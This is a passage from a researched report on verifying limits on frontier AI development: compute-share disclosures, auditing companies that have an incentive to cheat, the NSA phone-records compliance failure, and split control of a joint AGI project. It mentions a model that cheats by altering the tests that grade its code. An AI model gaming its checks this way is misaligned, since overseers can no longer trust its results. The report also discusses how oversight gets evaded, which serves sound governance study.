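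In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejects Amodei's premise that careful companies can make the risks very small and that Anthropic can lead the industry towards better practices by staying near the front. He argues that a company racing to stay in front also draws its rivals into the race, and that even the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further on frontier safety, and that obeying that law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

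Others objected that the wait was too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by at most 84 days, and by less if progress continued during them. He wants the company to stop instead.

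Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the 14-day wait has even less effect. The table compares the model's estimates with one for a cap on research computing that two of Lifland's colleagues proposed.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
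| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of computing from January 2027 | About a year until an explosive acceleration of AI progress |

These figures are rough medians from a group that favours the cap, and the last row measures the delay to a different event. The group is more cautious in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), where it judges caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It would combine the two if politics allowed, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more effect over the long term.

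Checking a waiting period requires an account of all the company's computing, just as checking a cap does, even though the wait involves only one model and one date. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that an auditor would have to confirm that no job inside the company was running the new model for research, that nobody was doing the research through the version sold to customers and bringing the results back in, and that the company had no other chips.

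### From a log to a published share

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could produce such an account, which they call a verified compute allocation disclosure.

The company first logs every workload. For a research job, the log records who owns it, what chips it used and when, its code and data, which AI agent started it, if any, and what further jobs it started. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company will use the exchange for training. It also includes a transcript, unless the company has agreed by contract not to store one. The network taps in Cankaya's design could test whether such a log is complete, but Dean and Larsen start from the company's own records.

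Next the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the H100, and the ratio it uses can change the result. Suppose a company does all its capabilities research on 1,000 new chips and serves customers on 1,000 old ones. Research takes 71% of the computing if the company rates a new chip as equal to 2.5 old ones, but 67% if it rates a new chip as equal to 2. A chip's advantage depends on the job, so both ratings might be defensible. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

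AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI within the company to support any of these. The company also estimates how many of its chips are idle, for instance because they are spares or have just arrived.

Finally, the company publishes the shares of computing, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. An outside auditor checks the disclosure, and the company reports any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen give two imaginary disclosures, one from a company working at full speed and one from a company that is pacing.

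| Use of computing | Full speed | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' requests that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customers' requests | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together count as capabilities work, which falls from 66% to 20% of computing. Most of the computing taken from research goes to paying customers, so the cap costs a company less than a pause would.

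However, capping the share of computing spent on this research does not cap the amount. Once the company has 3.3 times as much computing, 20% of it is as much computing as the original 66%. A company that buys chips quickly could return to its old level of research without breaking the cap, and better training methods would get it there sooner. Overseers would have to keep lowering the cap, as they would with the thresholds in the MIRI draft.

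### Auditing a company with a reason to cheat

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic scheme could verify a real slowdown. A company gains little by falsifying the published share if it is only a disclosure, but has a strong reason to understate it once it determines how fast the company may advance against its rivals. Dean and Larsen list at least seven kinds of attack, most of them on the logging stage. Lifland notes that such attacks can involve declared or undeclared computing, so an auditor has to guard against both rigged tests like Volkswagen's and concealed facilities like Iraq's.

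Dean and Larsen worry most that a company may rely on computing outside its own fleet or put capabilities work in the wrong category, because both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. When a target matters enough, people start to read every doubtful case in the way that helps them meet it. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They would put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53, a Californian law, requires of AI developers, and later in financial reports or another document where a false statement brings real penalties. Executives might still lie, and staff might conspire without telling them. But a chief executive who is liable for the figure has a reason to check it, so people who know the company's work would help the overseer.

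Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classed as other research, with bigger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the computing in that category really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of that work 96% of the time. If the proportion were 2%, a single sample would include some only 45% of the time, but samples from several fortnights would almost certainly include some. These are only the chances that a capabilities project appears in the sample, and readers would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

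Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure, though they are reasoning about a proposed scheme, not measuring a working one. The 6% could be a share of all the company's computing or of the reported figure. In the first case, a company that reports 15% might really be spending 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. In the second, the true share would be just under 16%. Either would be a large reduction from 66%, so the scheme could slow a company substantially without being exact. But in a close race, a company that believed its rivals were using 1.4 times their allowance might well stop obeying the cap too.

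### One project, three totals

The published share is a single number that anyone can compare with a cap, but it depends on thousands of decisions about what the computing work was for or what it achieved.

Suppose a company finds that its models sometimes cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests that grade their work. Its safety team builds a detector that finds cheating in old transcripts, removes those examples from the training data and retrains the model. The new model cheats less, and it also writes better code because it no longer earns rewards for fake solutions. The project took 4% of the company's computing that fortnight, 1% for the detector and 3% for the retraining. Undisputed capabilities work took another 18%, and the cap on such work is 20%.

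The problem here is classification, not logging or the conversion of chips. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety, and they name data filtering as a typical case. By that definition the whole project counts, which brings the total to 22% and breaks the cap. But they also allow a job to count as other research if its side effects on capabilities are minimal. If the gain in coding was tiny, the total is 18% and the company has complied. An auditor might reasonably count the retraining but not the detector, and arrive at 21%.

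To choose among these totals, an auditor must judge how much better the model became and whether the filtering caused the improvement. Even the team may not know until it has finished the retraining and used the computing. An outmatched auditor would probably have to ask the company, which would prefer 18%. The inspector of the joint AI project could not answer much the same question about a new training method. Here, the answer determines whether the company has kept to a numerical limit.

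The answer would be different under Anthropic's 14-day wait, which depends on a project's purpose. The wait covers research aimed at improving capabilities, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety and security work can use the new model from the start. The team was trying to stop the cheating, so the project could go ahead on the first day. Staff can classify a project by purpose before it begins, but an overseer has to judge the team's motives. Classifying by effects avoids that problem but requires someone to forecast what the project will do.

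Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line matters little so long as nobody can get large capability gains out of computing in the other categories. Their own example, the pacing disclosure, supports this to some extent. Other research takes 11% of the computing there, and if the company had mislabelled all of it, the true share for capabilities would be 31%, still less than half of 66%. The small size of the category limits the harm that misjudging it can do. This limit is weaker for the 52% that goes to customers, since much more research could be disguised as customer requests. But whether an account belongs to a real customer is a question of fact, which an auditor can investigate without understanding how to train a model.

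A strict definition, though, can discourage safety work. If the cheating project counts against the cap, the company has to give up other research it would rather do, so it may drop the project. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear accounting rules create loopholes, but they also want rules that do not discourage developers from reducing risks. These aims conflict here because a definition loose enough to exempt honest safety work also lets a dishonest company hide work that makes AI more capable.

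*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Gan asks where extra computing for safety should come from. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, taking the computing from customers reduces it to 51% in the model's baseline case. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. This suggests that a regulator might care more about the share going to safety than the share going to capabilities, although the result depends on the model's limits on delay and lost services. Gan also finds that fixing the shares before anyone knows what the safety technology will look like has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability.

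### Numbers that need less sorting

A stricter rule would be easier to check. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested starting with a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing on answering requests. Any research job would then break the rule, whatever its purpose. Companies would find a rule that permits some research easier to accept, but it would be harder to verify because the permitted research would have to be distinguished from the rest.

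The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would make the limit conditional. The government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies would move resources to other uses only after crossing a threshold. This avoids restricting research that may be harmless, but someone has to judge the risks before any measurement begins.

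Another approach is to base limits on measurements of the models themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a complete scheme would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better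 at both. The limit would also only determine when a company had to stop. Before the company could start again, someone would have to judge that its monitoring was good enough.

### Twenty-eight ways to check research

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research raise the same sorting problem. Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, later looked for ways to enforce them. His *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks those in each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. Five of the mechanisms, such as training researchers in the rules, support verification but do not themselves verify compliance.

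| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked highest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | AI research needs few chips and leaves little to find |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI that reviews all code | Proving that the review always runs and that nobody can fool it |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Does nothing about chips nobody has declared |
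| Spread of dangerous AI and methods | 3 | Preventing AI that can automate research | No test can show the most a model is able to do |

Scher thinks it would be straightforward to introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements by employees. A working model for whistleblowing already exists in the American securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The signed statements would come from five or more employees in different parts of an organisation, who would periodically declare that it was doing no forbidden research. Scher says this would be cheap but would not work against a highly competent cheat.

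Mechanisms that verify what chips are doing are the furthest from ready, and Scher expects them to need a great deal of research first. Distinguishing training from ordinary use would not be enough, because most realistic definitions of forbidden research would not match that distinction. A permitted experiment and a forbidden one may use the same amount of power. Scher leaves it to others to decide which research to forbid, and that decision will largely determine how hard it is to tell forbidden research from permitted research.

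One of Scher's favoured checks avoids part of the sorting, because inspectors would have a narrower question to answer than whether a project counts as capabilities research. They would review the code of training runs on large declared clusters for relevant new methods, without needing to find the research behind those methods or ask about its purpose. Somebody must still decide which new methods are relevant. A secret project could still invent methods on a few hidden chips, but it could not use them on the largest clusters without showing them to an inspector.

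Hidden chips remain the hardest problem. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing for about half of the new methods in two leading models. At a company with 100,000 H100s, eight chips are 0.008% of the total, far too little to show up in a published share. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable improvements behave differently at scale. Finding out which ideas are worth using therefore takes far more computing, so that stage is more likely to exceed a cap and to be noticed by an inspector.

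Automation could help an inspector, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But it would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only chips.

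## The NSA phone records: court rules for an agency the court could not follow

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, broke a court's rule every day for more than two and a half years. Unlike Iraq and Volkswagen, which knew they were breaking a rule and worked to hide it, the agency said it had not known. The rule was narrow and several institutions shared the job of enforcing it, but the agency's regular compliance reports to the court were wrong.

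In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, first let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody was investigating. Judge Reggie Walton later explained in the court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March that this would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse. The court agreed because the government swore that it needed the whole collection to find unknown terrorists and promised to search it only under strict rules.

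### One rule and several overseers

Under the main rule, an analyst could start a search from a phone number only if specific facts gave a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was linked to one of certain terrorist groups. The analyst could then list the number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and so on for three steps. If each number had contacts with 40 others and none overlapped, one search would reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 numbers, so testing the first number protected a great many people.

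Compliance looked easy to check, since somebody had either approved a number before the search or not. Seven senior people at the NSA could give approval. The agency's lawyers also had to review American numbers, to make sure the suspicion did not rest only on activities such as political speech. The Justice Department read a sample of the written justifications at least every 90 days. The court received a report with each application to renew the programme, about every three months. Oversight was divided among the agency, the Justice Department and the court, but only the NSA could see the computers.

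### The alert list

Before the court's first order, the agency had built an alert list to help analysts decide which new records to look at first. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, describes the list. Each day a computer compared the incoming phone records with thousands of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. It raised an alert if, for example, a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American one.

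If the listed number already had approval, the computer traced its contacts. If not, an analyst received the alert and considered whether the number met the standard. The agency was thus searching the records before assessing the suspicion, the reverse of what the court had ordered. On 15 January 2009, 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11%) had approval.

NSA staff thought this was lawful because the order restricted access to "archived data", which the agency took to mean records already stored in the database where analysts worked. The staff who designed the alert list therefore believed that the restriction did not cover new records that had yet to reach the database. An NSA lawyer approved the procedures on 25 May 2006, the day after the court's order, and added a reminder that the standard had to be met before anyone searched the archive.

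Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where to store the records and when they became an archive, so under its reading it could avoid the rule whenever it liked. The court had written a precise test for phone numbers but left the agency to decide when the test applied.

### What the court was told

The court received its first account of the alert list in August 2006. According to this account, the list held 3,980 numbers, and every foreign number on it had met the standard. An NSA lawyer had drafted the account, apparently believing that the list worked like one in another NSA programme. He asked colleagues to check that everything in the draft was "absolutely true". They did not correct it, and similar wording appeared in every later report until December 2008.

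Even the totals were wrong, because they came from a different list, the agency's record of numbers it had approved. The December report gave the length of the alert list as 27,090 numbers, about 9,000 too many.

On 9 January 2009 Justice Department lawyers visited the NSA for a briefing on the programme and asked how the alert process worked. They suspected that what an NSA staff member told them did not match the reports, and sent a follow-up email the same day. They received confirmation on 14 January and notified the court the next day. Justice Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions on the phone records, and the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the matter at any of them.

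The agency tried to repair the list and made another mistake. It loaded about 27,000 numbers from its record of approvals, including some 600 American numbers that its lawyers had never reviewed. Forty-six of those set off alerts before the agency shut the whole process down on 24 January.

### Confusion or deceit

On 28 January, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) asked who had known that the list contained unapproved numbers, and whether it should hold anyone in contempt or refer the matter to investigators. Alexander named eleven NSA employees who had known or might have known, most of them since May 2006. Five of the eleven were also on the distribution list for the inaccurate reports. An unknown number of other analysts had received alerts and might have realized this too.

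Those five are the best evidence for a deliberate breach, because they could compare the real list with the description the court was reading. The agency's interpretation of "archived" also suited it very well. Dean and Larsen expect AI companies under a cap to read doubtful cases in their own favour, and the NSA seems to have done much the same with this word.

But the Department of Justice reasonably argued that nobody had set out to deceive the court. Staff had written the procedures down and sent them to a lawyer. The author of the first report had asked others to look for errors, and the agency answered when somebody finally asked about the list. The NSA also seems to have gained little. Unapproved numbers could not start an automatic trace through the stored records, and the NSA found that none of the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the programme began with an unapproved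 number. But in one case, an alert from an unapproved number led a supervisor to approve it, and the search that followed gave the FBI 11 new numbers.

Alexander's explanation was that the people reviewing the first report had used the same words to mean different things without noticing. He added that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system. Some staff understood the software and others understood the court's order, and each group assumed the description made sense to the other.

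On balance, confusion explains the alert list better than a plot does, but nearly all the evidence comes from the NSA, which had reason to prefer the innocent explanation. Walton did not choose between the two. He found that the false reports had prevented both the government and the court from stopping daily violations for more than two years.

An unknowing breach can be harder to prevent than a deliberate one, because penalties deter only people who know they are breaking a rule. Employees also cannot report a violation that looks like normal work. The signed statements that Scher suggests collecting from AI researchers would not have helped either, since many NSA staff could have signed a false statement believing it was true. An AI-wielding body whose own systems write most of its code could easily end up in the same position, with no employee who knows every route to a restricted model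 or dataset.

### Analysts who did not know what they were searching

In addition to the alert list problem, 31 analysts searched the phone records over five days in April 2008 with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They had received training in the court's rules but did not realise they were searching that database. The NSA suspended their access, retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to confirm that they wanted to enter the phone records.

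One analyst then failed to install the new software and made more unapproved searches. Between December 2008 and January 2009, after the change was fully in place, two others made 280 improper searches. The government's accounts of this episode differ, and the court had no count of its own to check them against. Walton's order refers to 280 phone numbers and Alexander's declaration to 280 searches, while a review in June counted three analysts and 14 numbers over a slightly longer period.

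In February the NSA discovered a second automatic tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The tool showed analysts how often a number had been used and how many contacts it had, but not which database the answer came from.

Walton concluded that the agency had violated the rules so often that this safeguard "has never functioned effectively". He also held that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was now complying. A court overseeing a secret programme on this scale had to "rely heavily on the government", he wrote, and he no longer had enough confidence in the government to do that.

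He could have ended the collection, but he let the phone companies keep sending records because the government insisted that the collection was vital to national security. The court took over decisions about which numbers the NSA could search, which the agency had failed to control. The NSA now needed the court's approval for each number before searching the records for intelligence. In an emergency that threatened someone's life, it could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next working day.

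Walton also refused to accept new software as proof that the problem was solved. In another surveillance case, the NSA had installed a filter to block data it was not allowed to collect, and found in January 2009 that the filter at one site had not worked since the site opened the previous July.

### Drawing the map

To win back the court's confidence, the agency had to find out how its own system worked. A team of engineers, lawyers and analysts drew a diagram of everything that happened to the phone records, according to the review the agency finished on 25 June (NSA, 2009). They divided the system into 8 main components and 248 smaller ones, and compared these with 93 requirements taken from the court's papers. They found nine areas of concern beyond the problems already reported.

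| Problem | How it lasted |
|---|---|
| Nobody had audited a database of individual call records | The compliance office did not know that the database existed |
| About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to search results | The arrangement was older than the court's order, and nobody had changed it to fit |
| The agency had marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the required legal review | The agency stopped adding such numbers to the alert list in 2006 but kept adding them to its record of approvals |
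| Some 170 staff could open files of raw phone records | Technicians had copied the records to shared folders to do their work |

Several of these were less serious than they sound. Auditors later reviewed samples of searches in the forgotten database and found no improper ones. Few of the 170 staff had any reason to open the files. But the agency could give these reassurances only after it discovered that the database and the folders existed. In the summer of 2008, for example, it removed the link that outside analysts used, and it learned a year later that anyone who had saved the web address could still get in.

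The reviewers blamed "a basic lack of shared understanding" among the people responsible for operations, technology, law and oversight. They also acknowledged that overseers had concentrated on what analysts did with the records. The alert list ran automatically, so no one was checking it.

The NSA's most effective repair was software, installed on 20 February 2009, that rejected any unapproved number as the start of a manual search. The agency had previously relied on analysts to be careful. Audits of searches from mid-March to June found no further violations by its authorised staff. But the software did not cover the database that the compliance office had overlooked, and it did not yet stop an analyst from going beyond three steps. It also blocked technicians who needed to test whether the system was reading the records correctly, so the agency had to start building a way round it for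 them.

### Two numbers drawn at random

In three years, the Justice Department's lawyers never found a faulty decision among the approvals they sampled. But they sampled only the justifications for numbers that had gone through the approval process, so no sample, however large, could have included the unapproved numbers on the alert list.

Only 11% of the numbers on the alert list had approval, so an overseer who drew one at random and asked for its justification would have had an 89% chance of exposing the breach, and drawing two would have raised the chance to 99%. The overseer would not have needed to know anything about terrorism or signals intelligence. Counting the entries would also have revealed a problem, because the total would not have matched the one in the reports.

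In the terms used for AI workloads, recognition was easy and coverage was zero. The easy recognition supports the case for narrow limits, since a clerk could have enforced this one with access to the list the computer was actually using. But every overseer was working from a description of that list.

They also relied on the same description. The NSA's inspector general, who is supposed to be independent of the people running the programmes, believed that the numbers on the alert list had approval because the operational staff had said so. If three overseers each have an even chance of noticing a problem and look independently, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but if all three rely on the same false report, the second and third add very little.

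In April 2006, before the programme began, the inspector general's office suggested that the court's order spell out how the alert process worked, but operational staff did not adopt the suggestion. That September the office reported that the programme's controls were adequate and in some ways stricter than the court required, although it had not fully tested whether they worked in practice. It also recommended regularly comparing the log of searches with the list of approved numbers.

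That comparison is the check the rule most obviously needed. Managers agreed to it, but the logs were not in a usable form, and they said the work depended on borrowing two programmers for six to nine months. At the end of 2008 the agency was still relying on much more limited checks. The emptywheel blog post *Working Thread, Section 215 Dragnet Document Dump, Part II* (2013) quotes a later declaration by Alexander that audits before 15 January 2009 were spot checks or covered a single day's searches. A full comparison would probably have caught the 31 analysts within days. It could still have missed the alert list, because staff who did not regard the computer's automatic comparisons as searches may well have left them out of the log.

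Overseers would therefore have needed a map of every place the records went, made, or at least checked, by someone other than the operators. The NSA's team took a few months to produce one in 2009. The court could have required one in 2006, when there was less to map, as a condition of the first order.

### The agency's defence

The NSA disputed that its whole compliance system had failed. According to its review, the problems had no single cause, and many controls had worked as designed. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, made the same argument when he released the documents four years later. The statement reposted in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013) describes the false reports as unintentional and credits oversight, management and technology with uncovering the problems.

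This is partly true. Spot checks caught improper searches by analysts, the agency's own engineers found the second tool, and its review reported embarrassing facts that no outsider could have discovered. But the largest breach came to light only after the Justice Department asked a question, and much of the rest came out only after that, while the court was threatening to hold people in contempt. The review also missed some problems. Homan and Kincaid (2014), who summarised the case for a database of civil rights litigation, note that the NSA told the court of more mishandled data that September.

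### Leaving the records with the phone companies

The public learned of the bulk collection in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Congress replaced it two years later through the USA FREEDOM Act. Landau and Lubin (2020) explain in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that the act let the agency collect call records only in strictly limited ways and under an order from the surveillance court. The phone companies would keep the bulk of the records. The government could request those of a target's contacts and of the contacts' contacts, which cut the permitted search from three steps to two.

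This was a stronger structural limit than the 2006 rule. The old rule restricted what the NSA did with records it already held, and a badly designed program could break it without anyone noticing. Under the new law, the agency did not hold most of the records, so its programs could not search them, and nobody had to trust its account of how it handled the phone records of people with no connection to a target.

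On 28 June 2018 the NSA (2018) announced that it was deleting every call record it had acquired under the new law since 2015. Its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in data from the phone companies several months earlier. Lawfare (2018), a website on national security law, quotes the agency's admission that it had received some records it "was not authorized to receive". The agency deleted everything because it could not separate these records from the lawful ones.

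Under the new limit, somebody now had to check that the companies sent only what the court had allowed. Greg Nojeim, a privacy advocate quoted in the government technology magazine FCW, explained that one bad record at the first step of the two-step search can produce a huge number at the second. Suppose a company wrongly adds one number to the list of those a target has called. The agency then receives, without authority, the details of about 100 people if the number belongs to someone who has called 100 others, or 5,000 if it belongs to a busy office with 5,000 callers. In 2018 the agency obtained more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates, from 11 targets.

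The agency told reporters that it had dealt with the root cause, according to iNFOnews' *NSA deletes phone records, citing ‘technical irregularities’*. But documents that the American Civil Liberties Union later obtained showed another improper collection after the purge (*New Documents Reveal NSA Improperly Collected Americans’ Call Records Yet Again*). Walton had warned in 2009 against assuming that a technical fix would prevent the next problem.

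The EFF (2018), a digital rights group, argued that the NSA repeatedly blamed its breaches of federal law on technical problems supposedly beyond its control. That is a fair complaint about the pattern, but the second episode went better than the first in that the agency's own analysts noticed the fault and the agency made it public. The limit also reduced the damage, because the wrongly supplied records were a by-product of searches for particular targets, whereas the agency had run the alert list against the whole bulk collection every day.

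In early 2019 the NSA suspended the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body then reviewing it, quotes the agency as citing the programme's intelligence value, its costs, and concerns about compliance and the reliability of the data. The agency also dismantled the equipment that gathered the records, which made the suspension harder to reverse quietly than a promise to stop searching them would have been.

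The NSA gave up little by ending the programme. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) summarises the board's finding that the NSA had issued 15 reports based on the call records since 2015. Two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to a significant investigation. A body would have far more reason to keep a faulty programme running if the programme were producing better AI.

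## Split authority inside a joint AI project

The NSA's overseers could review only what the agency told them. A joint AI project could instead give each party part of the power to act, so that no party could train, unlock or release a model alone. Nobody has set up such a project, but researchers have described several ways to divide that power.

### Who could block what

The most detailed plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), whose author offers it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The plan copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built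 the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries influence over relatively few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

Votes depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Most matters need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Such decisions include what values to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

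The founders' agreement is the more important half of that rule. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would own the other 77%, and the American share of the usable votes would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on offer. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' agreement. If the project counted only usable votes, that wording would let the United States make every major decision by itself, including amending the treaty, and an observer who counted the votes correctly would find no breach.

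The plan also divides physical control. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights so that unlocking them would require six founders acting together. These measures guard against the United States trying to take over the data centres once they have produced AGI.

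Another suggestion is to divide the work by task. One project would carry out the first and most expensive stage of training, test the results for catastrophic risks, and do only as much further training as the tests and its own AI research require. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The training project could do nothing else, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend large profits on lobbying. Monitors would watch it closely, but even people who like the idea are unsure whether the monitors could robustly limit its power.

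*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the American government alone. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to stop it. The builders would have to convince the board that the next step was safe at four points: before the main training run, after it, before using the model inside the project, and before giving the model more access to data or computers. Each step would need a supermajority vote. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it.

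| Design | Power it divides | Breach that is easy to see | Breach that is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's nine founders | Running the project and approving major decisions | Releasing a model without the required votes | Treating a major decision as a routine one |
| Training-only project | Making models and profiting from them | Selling a product | Using the models privately to plan a political campaign |
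| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Building models and allowing the next step | Starting a training run without a vote | Leaving bad results out of the safety case |

The hard cases mostly depend on how terms are defined or on what the builders disclose. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, the founders vote on when to deploy a model, but thousands of copies might be writing the project's code before anyone calls that deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse avoids this by requiring a vote on internal use.

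The two designs also differ on the off switch. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the data centres off from outside networks to protect them from attack. That rules out a remote switch, so even the president would have to send a halt order through a designated person inside the project. Forethought's nine leaders might be thousands of kilometres from the machines, so they would need either a connection that an attacker might use or a trusted official beside the power supply in each building. An official would be harder to hack than a connection, but the host country could lock the official out.

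### Unlocking a model with three shares out of five

Suppose five governments want to lock a model so that any three of them can unlock it but no two can. A device picks a random key, encrypts the weights with it and splits the key into five shares, one for each government. It then erases the key, and the project destroys every unencrypted copy of the weights. When three governments enter their shares, the device rebuilds the key and unlocks the model.

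Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) set out the standard method of splitting a key. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, but a parabola needs three. The device picks a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the key, and gives each government a different point elsewhere on the curve.

In a toy version, the key is 7. The device picks two more numbers at random, 3 and 5, and uses the curve 7 + 3x + 5x². To keep the shares within a fixed range, it divides each result by 17 and keeps only the remainder.

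| Government | x | 7 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 33 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 61 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 99 | 14 |
| E | 5 | 147 | 11 |

Governments A, B and C recover the key by calculating 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. Any other three governments would use different multipliers and also get 7. Without C, A and B can work out only that the key equals C's share minus 3. C's share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key, so A and B know no more about the key than a stranger does. A real key would have around 10⁷⁷ possible values instead of 17.

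Shamir thought the method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate. The threshold sets how many parties are needed to unlock the model and how many can block it. With three of five, any three governments can unlock the model and any three can block the other two. Requiring all five would give each a veto, and one lost share would lock the model permanently. Forethought's six-of-nine threshold would let any four founders block the rest. Shamir also showed that an organiser can give an important party several shares. If A held three shares, it could unlock the model by itself, so an inspector has to count the shares as well as the parties holding them.

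The plain version is vulnerable to a participant who lies. If C enters 11 instead of 10, the calculation gives 8. C knows this is one too high and can work out the real key if the device displays the result, while A and B are left with a useless number. They will notice that the model stays locked, but they can't tell from the failure who lied, because any three numbers fit some curve. Tompa and Woll's *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* describes a small change that makes the scheme secure against this kind of cheating.

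No change to the arithmetic can protect the key before it is split or the weights after they are unlocked. Whoever ran the device on the first day may have kept a copy of the key. Once three governments have unlocked the model, the chips running it need the weights in a usable form, so the people who control those machines may be able to copy them and then use the model without anyone's shares.

### The internet's root key

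The managers of the internet's address system have used a shared key in public since 2010. The system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answer. Those signatures form a chain starting from one root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) for the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant machines in California and Virginia. PTI normally holds a ceremony about every three months, where a machine signs the working keys for a coming quarter.

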